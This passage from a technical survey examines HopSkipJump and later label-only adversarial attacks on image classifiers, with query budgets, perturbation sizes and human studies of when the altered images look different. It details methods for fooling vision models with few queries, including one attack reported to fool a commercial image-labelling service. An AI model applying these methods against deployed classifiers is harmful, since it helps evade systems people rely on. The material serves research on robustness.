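| 1,000 | 47 | 19 and 43 | 36 and 30 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 6 and 25 | 17 and 19 |
| 20,000 | 7 | 1 and 7 | 4 and 6 |

The first steps are about as long as the distance and can easily leave the fish region, so real runs are probably closer to the last column. If the two photographs differ by 100 grey levels per channel, a remainder of 36 means the fish still has more than a third of its full strength after 1,000 queries.

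### How quickly the change shrinks

The next table converts more of Chen and colleagues' medians to grey levels. The ℓ2 figures are averages per channel, and the ℓ∞ figures are maximums.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, targeted, ℓ2 | 47 | 25 | 7 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, ℓ2 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, ℓ2 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, ℓ2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
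| ImageNet, targeted, ℓ∞ | 84 | 56 | 23 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, ℓ∞ | 15 | 4 | 2 |

Early images look wrong mostly in targeted attacks on large images. On ImageNet, the change to the image is smaller after 1,000 queries of an untargeted attack than after 20,000 queries of a targeted one. Factors other than image size also matter. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, but the dataset has ten times as many classes. In targeted attacks on a ResNet, the median change after 1,000 queries was 28 grey levels on CIFAR-100, compared with 12 on CIFAR-10.

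Boundary Attack reduces distance so slowly that its results after 1,000 queries give a rough idea of where the ImageNet runs began. Its median distance was still 58 grey levels in targeted runs and 24 in untargeted ones. If HopSkipJump started from similar distances, its first 1,000 queries removed about three quarters of the distance in untargeted runs but less than a fifth in targeted runs.

Chen and colleagues also show pictures from runs on randomly selected images, at eight points between 100 and 25,000 queries. The picture at 100 queries should be the same as the first blend, because the attack has not yet taken a step. With the published settings, the first binary search and the first batch of probes take 126 queries on ImageNet and 118 on CIFAR-10.

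From these pictures they judge how many queries each kind of attack needs:

| Attack | Queries until the image looks good |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | about 500 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 to 20,000 |

The researchers judged the images themselves rather than testing viewers, and their standard varies. They describe the targeted CIFAR-10 images as indistinguishable to humans, but the untargeted ImageNet images only as good. The order of these judgments still agrees with the distances. In each row, the image looks good to them at a median change between about 2 and 15 grey levels.

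### Perceptual scores on faces

Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, evaluated ordinary HopSkipJump with two scores meant to be closer to human judgement than pixel distance is. LPIPS compares the internal features a neural network computes for each image. It is zero for identical images and increases as they become less alike. SIM measures the similarity of two faces, with higher scores for faces that are more alike.

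The attacks targeted two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on celebrity photographs. One predicted gender, and the other predicted which of 307 identities the photograph showed. Each run started from a photograph of another person with the target label.

| Queries | LPIPS, gender | SIM, gender | LPIPS, identity | SIM, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.313 | 0.538 |
| 1,000 | 0.340 | 0.621 | 0.287 | 0.569 |
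| 3,000 | 0.181 | 0.724 | 0.187 | 0.663 |
| 5,000 | 0.122 | 0.780 | 0.132 | 0.728 |
| 10,000 | 0.068 | 0.840 | 0.067 | 0.821 |
| 20,000 | 0.037 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.895 |

The LPIPS score for the gender classifier fell by a factor of 13 between 500 and 20,000 queries, even though HopSkipJump never computes LPIPS. This is good evidence that early images look wrong mostly because they are still far from the originals. When the attack shrinks the ℓ2 distance far enough, the perceptual scores improve too.

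LPIPS scores from two other papers help to put these numbers in context. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports 0.006 for saving an image as a nearly lossless JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has average scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 when the attack may change each pixel value by up to 8, 16 and 32 grey levels. By this measure, HopSkipJump's image of a face after 500 queries on the gender classifier is more distorted than the average RAID image at 32 levels. After 5,000 queries it falls between the 8-level and 16-level averages, and after 10,000 it is about as different from the original as the cropped image. The comparison is rough because LPIPS scores depend on the images and on the network used to compute them.

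Na and colleagues conclude that label-only attacks based on norms produce images that are "not perceptually plausible in an early stage of the attack", meaning at fewer than 5,000 queries. They also mention visible artificial noise in these images, which is consistent with the grain that HopSkipJump's steps add.

Na and colleagues word their claim more broadly than their results support. All their results are for targeted attacks on faces. Because the gender classifier has only two classes, a targeted attack on it has the same goal as an untargeted one, but it still starts from someone else's face instead of a noisy copy of the original. Untargeted runs that start from noise are much closer to the original by 1,000 queries, even on ImageNet. Na and colleagues also present a rival method, which searches the codes of a generative model instead of the pixels.

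### Why one distance can look like many things

The remaining difficulty is that changes with the same ℓ2 distance can look very different. On an ImageNet picture, a distance of 1.52 can come from changing every value by one grey level, which is nearly invisible, or from changing a single dark pixel by 224 levels in all three channels, which leaves a bright dot. A square patch k pixels wide gives the same distance if all its values change by 224/k levels, so a patch 16 pixels wide would change by 14.

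*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) shows the same effect in a set of altered photographs with equal ℓ2 distances, where changes confined to a patch tend to be easier to see than changes spread over the picture.

A norm doesn't capture this because it doesn't depend on where the changes are. It raises their sizes to a power and adds them up, so shuffling the changes among the pixels leaves the total the same. A smudge on the cat's eye and the same values scattered over the background are therefore the same distance from the original image. Choosing a different p doesn't help, since this is true of every p-norm.

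*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that people see changes more easily on flat areas than on textured ones, and are more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue. The paper therefore scales its watermark by a map of the smallest visible change at each pixel. HopSkipJump has no such map, so its probes and steps add noise of the same strength to flat areas, such as a clear sky, as to textured ones, such as a cat's fur.

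A norm can rank images in the wrong order. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example with handwritten digits in which digits of another class are closer to the original than a noisy copy of it is, whether distance is measured by ℓ0, ℓ1 or ℓ2. A 7 and a 9 in the example have an ℓ2 distance of 3.21, only slightly more than the 3.0 that Chen and colleagues allowed when they tested defences on the same kind of digits.

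### What people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any norm matches human perception. Of the 32 papers on adversarial attacks they had reviewed, 27 used pixel norms. About half of those 27 did so because earlier papers had, and none of the others gave evidence that a norm matches human perception.

Their experiment used the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. A participant saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, 299 pixels on each side, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change to it one step at a time. They submitted the picture as soon as it looked different from the original, and could step back to see the original again. Each participant did this for ten kinds of change to each photograph.

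Sen and colleagues added four trials to check whether participants were paying attention. In each, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20, and they dropped anyone who submitted a picture outside steps 18 to 22 in any of the four. This left 42 of the 68 participants.

In eight of the ten kinds of change, every altered value moved by the same number of grey levels, a. If s values change by a, the p-norm of the change is

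a × s^(1/p)

This makes it possible to test all norms at once. If people judged by a p-norm, two changes to the same photograph with equal s would become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. The table shows the median a at which participants noticed the change.

| Photograph | Altered values | Number of values | Noticed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | red channel, scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
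| Cat | red channel, around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Panda | red channel, scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | all three channels of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | central square | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |

The first two rows rule out every p. With the same number of values altered, participants noticed the change at 37 grey levels when it was on the eyes but only at 62 when the pixels were scattered, a difference far too large to be chance. The panda's last two rows conflict with norms in another way. Changing more values by the same amount can never reduce a norm, so if norms matched perception, people would notice a change to the whole picture at least as early as a change to part of it. They noticed the square first, probably because its edges stood out against the black-and-white animal.

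No norm gives a consistent distance at which people detect a change, but some come closer than others. Sen and colleagues divided the distance at detection by the size of the photograph, then compared how much the result varied between people and kinds of change. It varied least for p = 3. It varied more for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the two norms that HopSkipJump offers, and it still varied a lot even for p = 3.

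The last two kinds of change were adversarial perturbations made with white-box attacks. For the macaw, participants noticed the perturbation from one of these attacks, projected gradient descent, at a median ℓ2 distance equal to about 2 grey levels per channel, but noticed an equal change to every value only at about 8.5. If HopSkipJump's grain is as visible as the projected gradient descent perturbation, then in a typical untargeted ImageNet image it is still well above the 2-level threshold after 1,000 queries, at 6 grey levels, and slightly below it after 5,000, at 1.5.

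That comparison is strict because the participants could flip back to the original. Someone who sees only the altered picture would probably miss more of the changes. The study also used only three photographs, so its thresholds are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### What people still recognise

An adversarial example only has to leave the original content recognizable to a person, which is a looser standard than leaving no noticeable change. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested recognition in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. They asked 399 people to choose one of ten labels for small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Separate groups saw the unaltered images, adversarial examples made to stay similar to them, and images altered within about the same distance to mislead people as well as the network.

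| Distance | Unaltered | Altered to stay similar | Altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0: 4% to 5% of pixels, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2: 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞: 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of correct labels. For ℓ0, one of the researchers edited digits by hand until the network, and presumably a person, would read a different number. For the other two distances, an attack on the network either raised or lowered structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and local patterns.

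A small norm is therefore not sufficient for two images to look alike, nor is it necessary. Sharif and colleagues cite published examples of shifted and rotated CIFAR-10 images that people find very similar to the originals, even though each is at an ℓ2 distance of at least 15.8 from its original.

The distances in the table are larger than many that HopSkipJump reaches. An ℓ2 distance of 6 on CIFAR-10 is a change of 28 grey levels per channel, and the attack gets far below that within 1,000 queries, even in targeted runs, where the attacker chooses the wrong label. On ImageNet, targeted runs are still near 28 grey levels after about 5,000 queries, although people may find larger pictures easier to recognise with the same change per channel.

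Sharif and colleagues stress that their result does not mean the changes in ordinary adversarial examples are visible. They altered the third group of images specifically to mislead people, which most attackers have no reason to do. Targeted HopSkipJump is a partial exception, because it starts from a real photograph of the target class. Early in a run, the remaining traces of the fish are the kind of change most likely to make a person say "fish" too. Such an image fools the classifier only in a weak sense, since a person might also hesitate over the label.

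### Newer studies with a fixed limit

Recent human studies mostly fix the ℓ∞ distance. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) found that people almost always missed perturbations limited to one grey level per pixel, the smallest tested, and detected those limited to 4 and 8 grey levels fairly often but not reliably.

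*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a similar trend for faces. Its method adds noise to photographs so that image generators can't learn to imitate the person in them. Participants spotted the noise 88% of the time at 16 grey levels, 61% at 8 and 35% at 4. By the ℓ∞ medians above, untargeted HopSkipJump on ImageNet falls from about 16 grey levels at 1,000 queries to about 4 at 5,000. Targeted runs are still above 16 after 20,000 queries.

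The type of attack matters as much as the limit. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) asked 127 people to rate images from four score-based attacks, all with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. The table shows how often participants rated an image as unaltered or only slightly altered.

| Attack | How it changes the image | Unaltered or slightly visible |
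|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | adds wave patterns, mainly smooth ones | 82% |
| ECLIPSE | adds blurred noise | 63% |
| SimBA | changes single values | 27% |
| Square Attack | adds coloured squares | 9% |

Images with the same maximum change could look nearly untouched or obviously damaged. Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher alteration scores to all the images, including the untouched photographs, so the percentages also depend on who took the survey. The survey went out through a student mailing list and social media, and Panebianco and colleagues assume most respondents were under 30.

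HopSkipJump was not one of the four attacks, but its grain is unsmoothed, like SimBA's. The evidence is mixed on whether an attacker could make its images less conspicuous at the same distance by smoothing the random directions. The similarity to SimBA suggests so, but when Panebianco and colleagues removed the blur from ECLIPSE, more than half of the participants found the blurred version more visible.

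*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) finds similar differences between attacks on models that answer questions about images. Ten people looked at 40 pictures from four attacks, all with a limit of 16 grey levels, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% from each of the two best. All 40 pictures were altered, so the percentages rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice a change. In a separate test that mixed altered and clean pictures, participants flagged 42% of the pictures from one of the two best attacks at the same limit. In the study of faces, people spotted noise with this limit 88% of the time.

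### Why researchers keep using norms

The case for norms is stronger when comparing images with the same kind of change. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied six white-box attacks at five strengths each to twelve ImageNet photographs. In a laboratory, eighteen observers saw each of the 360 results beside its original and rated the damage from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The table shows how closely several measures matched the average ratings.

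| Measure | Correlation after fitting a curve | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |
| ℓ0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| ℓ2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| MAD, a model of visible distortion | 0.977 | 0.973 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that measures from image-quality research should replace them. Their data support this for ℓ∞ but hardly for ℓ2. When all images have the same size, as they did here, PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is only the ℓ2 distance on a logarithmic scale, so the two have the same rank correlation. PSNR scores higher in the other column only because the logarithmic scale suited the fitted curve better. ℓ2 ties for second place among the study's 18 measures in how well it orders the images, ahead of SSIM.

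This result is compatible with that of Sen and colleagues. Fezza and colleagues' images ranged from untouched to badly damaged, and the attacks mostly spread their changes over the whole picture, so the strength of the change determined most ratings. Sen and colleagues kept the number of altered values the same and moved them around, a difference that a norm doesn't measure. The ℓ2 distance is thus reasonable for comparing two label-only attacks that both leave grain on the picture. It is less reliable for comparing grain with traces of a fish, or for deciding that an image has become invisible.

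The obvious replacements for pixel distance have similar faults. SSIM, the features of a deep network (Inception V3), and earth mover's distance, which measures how much brightness would have to move to turn one image into the other, all failed Sen and colleagues' test. For the macaw, the median feature distance at the point of detection was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for an adversarial perturbation. An adversarial perturbation is designed to change what the network computes, so the network's features unsurprisingly exaggerate it.

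LPIPS also relies on network features, but it uses several layers and weights fitted to human judgements, so this result is a reason for caution about LPIPS but doesn't refute it. *RAID* similarly treats a low LPIPS as a sign of less measured distortion, without claiming that people can't see the change.

SSIM can also rank images in the wrong order. Sharif and colleagues found a score of 0.89 for photographs of two different animals, but only 0.77 for one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it. They recommend that researchers test adversarial examples on people until a better measure exists.

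Attacks that set no distance limit still need such tests. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a method for running them on these attacks, which are often claimed to be imperceptible. In its evaluation, attacks that use diffusion models, a type of image generator, were generally harder to notice than those that change colours, but more complex attacks were not always harder to notice.

Another option is to let people steer the attack. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, built a label-only attack that generates a small set of candidate images and asks a person to pick those most similar to the original. It then generates the next set from the chosen images. The attack needs no distance formula, because the person's choices are enough to guide the search. On small images such as digits and traffic signs, it found adversarial examples after asking the person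 about ten questions. Different people made similar choices, which sometimes differed from the images closest to the original in ℓ1 norm.

HopSkipJump could not easily use human judgments in place of pixel distance, because its binary search and step lengths both depend on a numerical distance. A person can say which of two images is closer to the original, but not by how much.

Borji questions whether the changes need to be invisible. Many systems process millions of images with nobody checking them, and an attacker can wait until no one is watching. In either case, the attacker could stop after a few hundred queries and submit the cross-fade of cat and fish. But a cross-fade reveals little about the classifier's weaknesses, because "fish" is not clearly the wrong label for a picture in which a fish is plainly visible.

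## Later attacks that need fewer queries

Since 2019, researchers have proposed many label-only attacks that find adversarial examples closer to the original image with the same number of queries. Some keep HopSkipJump's loop but restrict its probes to fewer dimensions. Others use the gradient estimate to choose a better move, or don't estimate the gradient at all.

### Probing in fewer dimensions

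By the cosine formula, the accuracy of a gradient estimate depends on the number of probes divided by the dimension. More probes cost queries, but the attacker can reduce the dimension for free. Li and colleagues' attack, QEBA, is HopSkipJump with one change: it draws the random directions from a subspace of n dimensions instead of from all d. The expected cosine is then

c · ρ · √(B/n)

where c is between 2/π and 1, as before, and ρ is the share of the gradient's length that lies inside the subspace. In a randomly chosen subspace, ρ is about √(n/d), which cancels the gain exactly. The subspace therefore has to contain more of the gradient than chance would give it. QEBA offers three:

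- **Spatial:** draw a 56 × 56 noise image and enlarge it smoothly to 224 × 224. Neighbouring pixels then change together, which suits gradients because their values at neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.
- **Frequency:** add up random amounts of the smoothest wave patterns of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), the transform behind JPEG compression.
- **Learned:** compute gradients for 280,000 images on five other networks, and keep the directions in which these gradients vary most.

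Each subspace has 9,408 dimensions, a 16-fold reduction. That alone would multiply the cosine by 4, but Li and colleagues found that the gradient's projection onto the subspace has only about half the gradient's length (ρ = 0.5), so the cosine only doubles. With 100 probes on ImageNet, it rises from 0.02 to 0.04, which would otherwise take 400 probes. They report "around 0.06", but their formula gives at most 0.052.

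In targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 using 50 image pairs, HopSkipJump got within an ℓ2 distance of about 12 on 50% of the pairs after 10,000 queries, while the three versions of QEBA did so on 74% to 76%. The version with a learned subspace did no better than the other two, although it needs five extra networks. Li and colleagues suspect that the 280,000 gradients used to learn the subspace were too few for so many dimensions.

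The subspace also affects how the altered images look. In a test on Microsoft's face detector, both attacks started from a photograph of a cat and had to produce an image that was close to a photograph of a woman's face but in which the detector found no face. After thousands of queries, HopSkipJump's images still showed two cat ears behind the woman's head, while QEBA's changes were smoother.

The drawback of a smaller subspace is that the closest adversarial example the attack can reach inside it may be farther from the original. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues measured this trade-off on 100 images in their paper on *CGBA*, an attack described below. The table shows the ℓ2 distance for untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

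| Dimensions used | After 1,000 queries | After 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 84,672 | 10.49 | 1.19 |
| 37,632 | 7.02 | 0.96 |
| 9,408 | 5.29 | 0.88 |
| 2,352 | 4.72 | 1.05 |
| about 1,000 | 4.81 | 1.41 |

The best size depends on the budget. With few queries, an accurate estimate matters most, and with many, the attack needs more freedom.

### A better move from the same estimate

HopSkipJump steps away from the boundary along its gradient estimate and then returns in a straight line towards the original. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that a step of the same length in a different direction ends closer to the original. Its Tangent Attack places a half-sphere of radius R around the boundary point, on the side with the wanted label, and treats every point on it as a possible step. If the boundary is flat,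 the best choice is a point where a line from the original just touches the half-sphere. In high dimensions there are many such points, and the attack takes the one farthest from the boundary, which a formula gives without any queries.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the attack starts at (1, 3). A step of length 1 along the gradient leads to (2, 3), and the return from there ends at (1, 1.5), a distance of 1.80. The return from the tangent point, (1.8, 2.4), ends at (1, 1.33), a distance of 1.67.

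The gain is smaller on ImageNet, where the estimate is nearly perpendicular to the line between the image and the cat. From distance D, a HopSkipJump step of length R turns that line by arctan(R/D), and a tangent step turns it by arcsin(R/D). For R = D/4, which is HopSkipJump's first trial step at iteration 16, the angles are 14.0° and 14.5°. The angles differ much only for long steps, which come early in a run. Measurements by Reza and colleagues fit this. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, the median distance after 2,500 queries was 46.6 for Tangent Attack and 51.5 for HopSkipJump, but after 20,000 queries the medians were 7.9 and 8.0. They used a version of Tangent Attack that replaces the half-sphere with a half-ellipsoid to allow for curved boundaries.

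#### Searching along a semicircle

Two other attacks, GeoDA and the untargeted version of qFool, don't use the current image after estimating the gradient. They start at the original image and search along the estimated direction until the label changes. If the estimate is exact and the boundary is flat, this finds the closest point on the boundary. If the cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.02 and a flat boundary is at distance 1, the search has to go out to a distance of 50. GeoDA reduces this problem by working with only 5,625 DCT patterns, but if the boundary curves away, the search may never reach it.

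CGBA searches along a semicircle instead. The semicircle lies in the plane that contains the original, the current boundary point and the estimated direction, and its diameter runs from the original to the boundary point. No point on the semicircle is farther from the original than the boundary point is, so the search can't increase the distance. If the boundary is flat, it crosses the semicircle at the boundary's closest point to the original in that plane, because any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle.

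In the two-dimensional example, the semicircle passes through (1, 0), the best possible point, so CGBA finishes in one iteration. In the earlier ImageNet example, the image is at distance 40 from the cat, the flat boundary is at distance 1, and the cosine is 0.02. The semicircle then crosses the boundary at distance 31.2 from the cat. HopSkipJump can match that only if it happens to choose the best step length.

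To find the crossing, CGBA tests points on the semicircle at angles of 45°, 67.5° and so on, measured at the original, until the wanted label disappears. It then narrows down the angle by binary search.

This works well when the boundary is nearly flat, as it tends to be in untargeted attacks, where any of 999 classes counts as success. The region of a single class such as "fish" can be a narrow wedge seen from the cat image, and the search may then end at a boundary point farther from the cat image than necessary. Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted cases and saw this difference. They therefore built CGBA-H for targeted attacks. It tests smaller and smaller angles until the label is "fish", then searches straight towards the cat image. After 5,000 queries in targeted attacks on the ResNet-50, the median distance was 41.7 for CGBA, 34.6 for HopSkipJump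 and 21.8 for CGBA-H.

CGBA also uses only 9,408 dimensions, so the semicircle accounts for only part of its lead. In untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump's median distance after 1,000 queries was 13.4. CGBA's was 10.5 with 84,672 dimensions and 5.3 with 9,408, so most of the early gain came from the smaller subspace. After 10,000 queries, these medians were 2.5, 1.2 and 0.9, so most of the gain by then came from CGBA's other changes. This split is rough because the attacks ran on different samples of images and CGBA starts with 30 probes per estimate instead of 100.

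#### The two-thirds rule

In *TtBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) also look for a better direction between the current one and the estimated gradient. They mix the two with a weight k. As k grows from zero, the distance to the boundary first falls and then rises. A binary search finds the value, called k_bridge, at which the distance returns to its starting value. If the boundary is flat, the direction with the shortest distance is halfway, by angle, between the directions at k = 0 and k = k_bridge. On real networks, they observed that a weight of two thirds of k_bridge is nearly optimal.

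### No gradient estimate at all

While HopSkipJump sends a batch of probes to estimate the gradient, its image doesn't get closer to the original. Maho and colleagues point out that a plot of distance against queries therefore has long flat stretches. Since the batch size hardly affects overall speed, their attack, SurFree, skips gradient estimation entirely.

SurFree draws a random direction at right angles to the line between the original and the current image. The line and this direction define a plane, where SurFree searches the same circle as CGBA. It tries turning by 30° to either side, then by 20°, then by 10°. If one of these points keeps the wanted label, a binary search refines the angle. If all six fail, SurFree drops the direction, makes its test angles 2% smaller and draws again. Each new direction is at right angles to up to 100 earlier ones, so the attack does not soon search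 the same direction again.

In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-18, SurFree found adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance of 10 for 44% of images after 500 queries, compared with 32% for QEBA, 25% for GeoDA and 13% for HopSkipJump. QEBA overtook SurFree at about 3,750 queries.

Gradient estimates can still be a good use of queries despite these results. On a flat boundary, B probes give a squared cosine of 2B/(πd), and fully searching k separate random directions gives k/d, so one fully searched direction achieves as much as about π/2, or 1.57, probes. A full search usually takes more queries than that. Much of SurFree's speed comes from its choice of directions, which are built from smooth patterns in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. Its mean distance after 1,000 queries was 10.2 with these patterns and 17.2 with plain pixel noise. When Reza and colleagues gave CGBA and SurFree the same number of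 dimensions, CGBA reached a smaller distance after both 1,000 queries (7.0 against 8.4) and 10,000 queries (0.96 against 1.58).

*Triangle Attack* (2021) also works in random planes. The original, the current image and the next candidate form a triangle. In a triangle, the longer of two sides is opposite the larger angle, so the candidate is closer to the original than the current image is whenever the angle at the candidate is larger than the angle at the current image. The attack chooses angles that meet this condition and submits the resulting point. It improves quickly at first but then makes little further progress. In Reza and colleagues' untargeted test on the ResNet-50, its median distance after 1,000 queries was 6.3, less than half of HopSkipJump's. After 20,000 queries it was still 4.7, while HopSkipJump had reached 1.8.

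### Searching over directions

Another line of work changes what the attacker minimises. For a direction θ, define

g(θ) = the smallest r > 0 for which φ(x* + r · θ/‖θ‖) = +1

The function g(θ) is the distance from the original to the boundary along the direction θ, or infinity if the line never reaches a label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g. Unlike the label, which changes abruptly, g usually changes gradually with the direction, so the attacker can use standard optimisation methods.

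Opt Attack, the first of this line, estimates the slope of g by measuring it in slightly different directions, and each measurement takes a binary search. Sign-OPT finds only whether a small turn makes g larger or smaller. This takes one query, which submits the point at the old distance along the new direction and checks the label. Sign-OPT then averages 200 random turns, counting each as positive if g grew and negative if it shrank. This is nearly the same as HopSkipJump's estimate, since a small turn at a fixed distance is a small sideways step from the boundary point.

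#### Directions made of plus and minus signs

RayS, from 2020, is an untargeted ℓ∞ attack. The best ℓ∞ perturbations tend to change every channel by the full allowed amount, so RayS searches only directions in which each entry is +1 or −1. It starts with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole picture. Then it flips the signs in each half of the image in turn, then in each quarter, and so on, and keeps every flip that reduces g.

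RayS uses queries to measure g precisely after each improvement. *ADBA* (2024) saves most of these queries by comparing two candidate flips at one trial distance. If only one gives a wrong label there, it is the better flip. If both do, the attack shortens the distance and tests again. One version of the attack sets the trial distance at the median of the typical boundary distances. Each flip then has about an even chance of giving a wrong label, which maximizes the chance that only one does.

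*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which improves the starting direction. Without querying the model, DPAttack measures how strongly each DCT pattern varies across the blocks of the original image, draws random noise with the same profile, and keeps only the signs of that noise. On a ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary along such a direction was 0.078, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise. The signs form patches, and DPAttack flips whole patches. Depending on the block size, this leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units to flip instead of 150,528.

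DPAttack also worked on commercial services. With a limit of 0.05, or 13 grey levels, one version fooled Google Cloud Vision on every test image, with a median of 21 queries.

#### Momentum

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, from December 2025, introduces ARS-OPT, which keeps Sign-OPT's probes but adds a momentum term that accumulates past updates. ARS-OPT estimates the slope of g at a point between the current direction and the momentum, where the search is heading, and then updates both. For an idealised version, the paper proves that the gap to the best distance shrinks like 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof needs g to be convex, which isn't guaranteed for real networks.

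Momentum helped targeted attacks most. In targeted attacks on a Swin Transformer, the mean ℓ2 distance after 20,000 queries was 7.0 for ARS-OPT and 20.0 for Sign-OPT. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, an older convolutional network, ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries, with a mean distance of 9.3 compared with 8.8.

#### Finding any direction to the target

In targeted attacks, most sign directions never reach the target class. *GuidedRay* (September 2026) measured this on ImageNet, using directions built from the signs of the difference between another photograph and the original. These directions reached the target class in 0.5% of cases when the other photograph was chosen at random, and in 10% when it came from the target class.

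GuidedRay therefore makes many variants of the fish photograph by rotating it, cropping it, changing its colours or adding noise. For each variant, it takes the signs of the difference from the cat and submits one point along that direction. As soon as the model labels one of these points "fish", GuidedRay continues with RayS's block flips. Varied directions help because nearly identical ones tend to fail together.

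### Recent comparisons

The table gives ImageNet results from papers that report their own runs of HopSkipJump. Each row is a separate experiment, so only figures in the same row are comparable. ARS-OPT-S is ARS-OPT with probes limited to 9,408 dimensions.

| Source | Network and task | Metric | Queries | HopSkipJump | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reza and colleagues | ResNet-50, untargeted | median ℓ2 | 5,000 | 3.76 | Tangent 3.77, SurFree 2.65, CGBA 1.44 |
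| Reza and colleagues | ResNet-50, targeted | median ℓ2 | 20,000 | 7.99 | Tangent 7.87, CGBA-H 4.03 |
| *Improving the Convergence Rate* | Inception-v4, untargeted | mean ℓ2 | 10,000 | 11.65 | GeoDA 9.69, CGBA-H 4.10, ARS-OPT-S 3.92, QEBA 3.66 |
| *Improving the Convergence Rate* | Inception-v4, targeted | mean ℓ2 | 20,000 | 19.52 | CGBA-H 11.56, QEBA 9.25, ARS-OPT-S 7.38 |
| *Improving the Convergence Rate* | Swin Transformer, targeted | mean ℓ2 | 20,000 | 12.75 | CGBA-H 10.83, QEBA 8.91, ARS-OPT-S 3.79 |
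| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50, untargeted | success within ℓ∞ 0.05 | 1,000 | 20.5% | TtBA 32.5%, RayS 89.5%, ADBA 93.5%, DPAttack 97.5% |
| *GuidedRay* | DenseNet-121, targeted | success within ℓ∞ 0.2 | 5,000 | 35.5% | RayS 0%, Tangent 33.3%, GuidedRay 40.2% |

The rows can't be combined, as HopSkipJump's scores illustrate. After 10,000 untargeted queries, its median distance was 2.5 on Reza and colleagues' ResNet-50, while its mean distance was 11.65 on Inception-v4.

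The most informative comparison is between HopSkipJump and QEBA, because they differ mainly in the space from which they draw their probes. On Inception-v4, QEBA's smaller subspace cut the distance by two thirds in untargeted attacks and by half in targeted ones. This fits the earlier calculation that high dimension hinders a label-only attack more than the lack of scores does. On the Swin Transformer, however, ARS-OPT beat QEBA while searching the full space, reaching a distance of 7.0.

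HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ result on the ResNet-50 looks too low, as does its score in the RayS paper. Liu and colleagues measured a success rate of only 21% after 5,000 queries, but in the original HopSkipJump experiments the median distance after 5,000 queries was already well within the limit. RayS and its successors would probably still lead with 1,000 queries, since HopSkipJump's original median was just outside the limit at that point.

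### Targeted attacks on large images are still slow

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet picture now needs few queries. After 1,000 queries on the ResNet-50, CGBA's median change is about 4 grey levels per channel. Targeted attacks need more. CGBA-H's median change is 37 grey levels after 1,000 queries, 14 after 5,000 and 6 after 10,000, so the fish probably still shows through in the early images.

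Extra models give limited help. In 2025, Ma and colleagues introduced Prior-OPT, which adds gradients from networks on the attacker's own computer to the ray search. With two such networks, it had the lowest targeted distance on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries, though this was still large at 42.6, or 21 grey levels. After 20,000 queries its distance was 18.0, about twice QEBA's.

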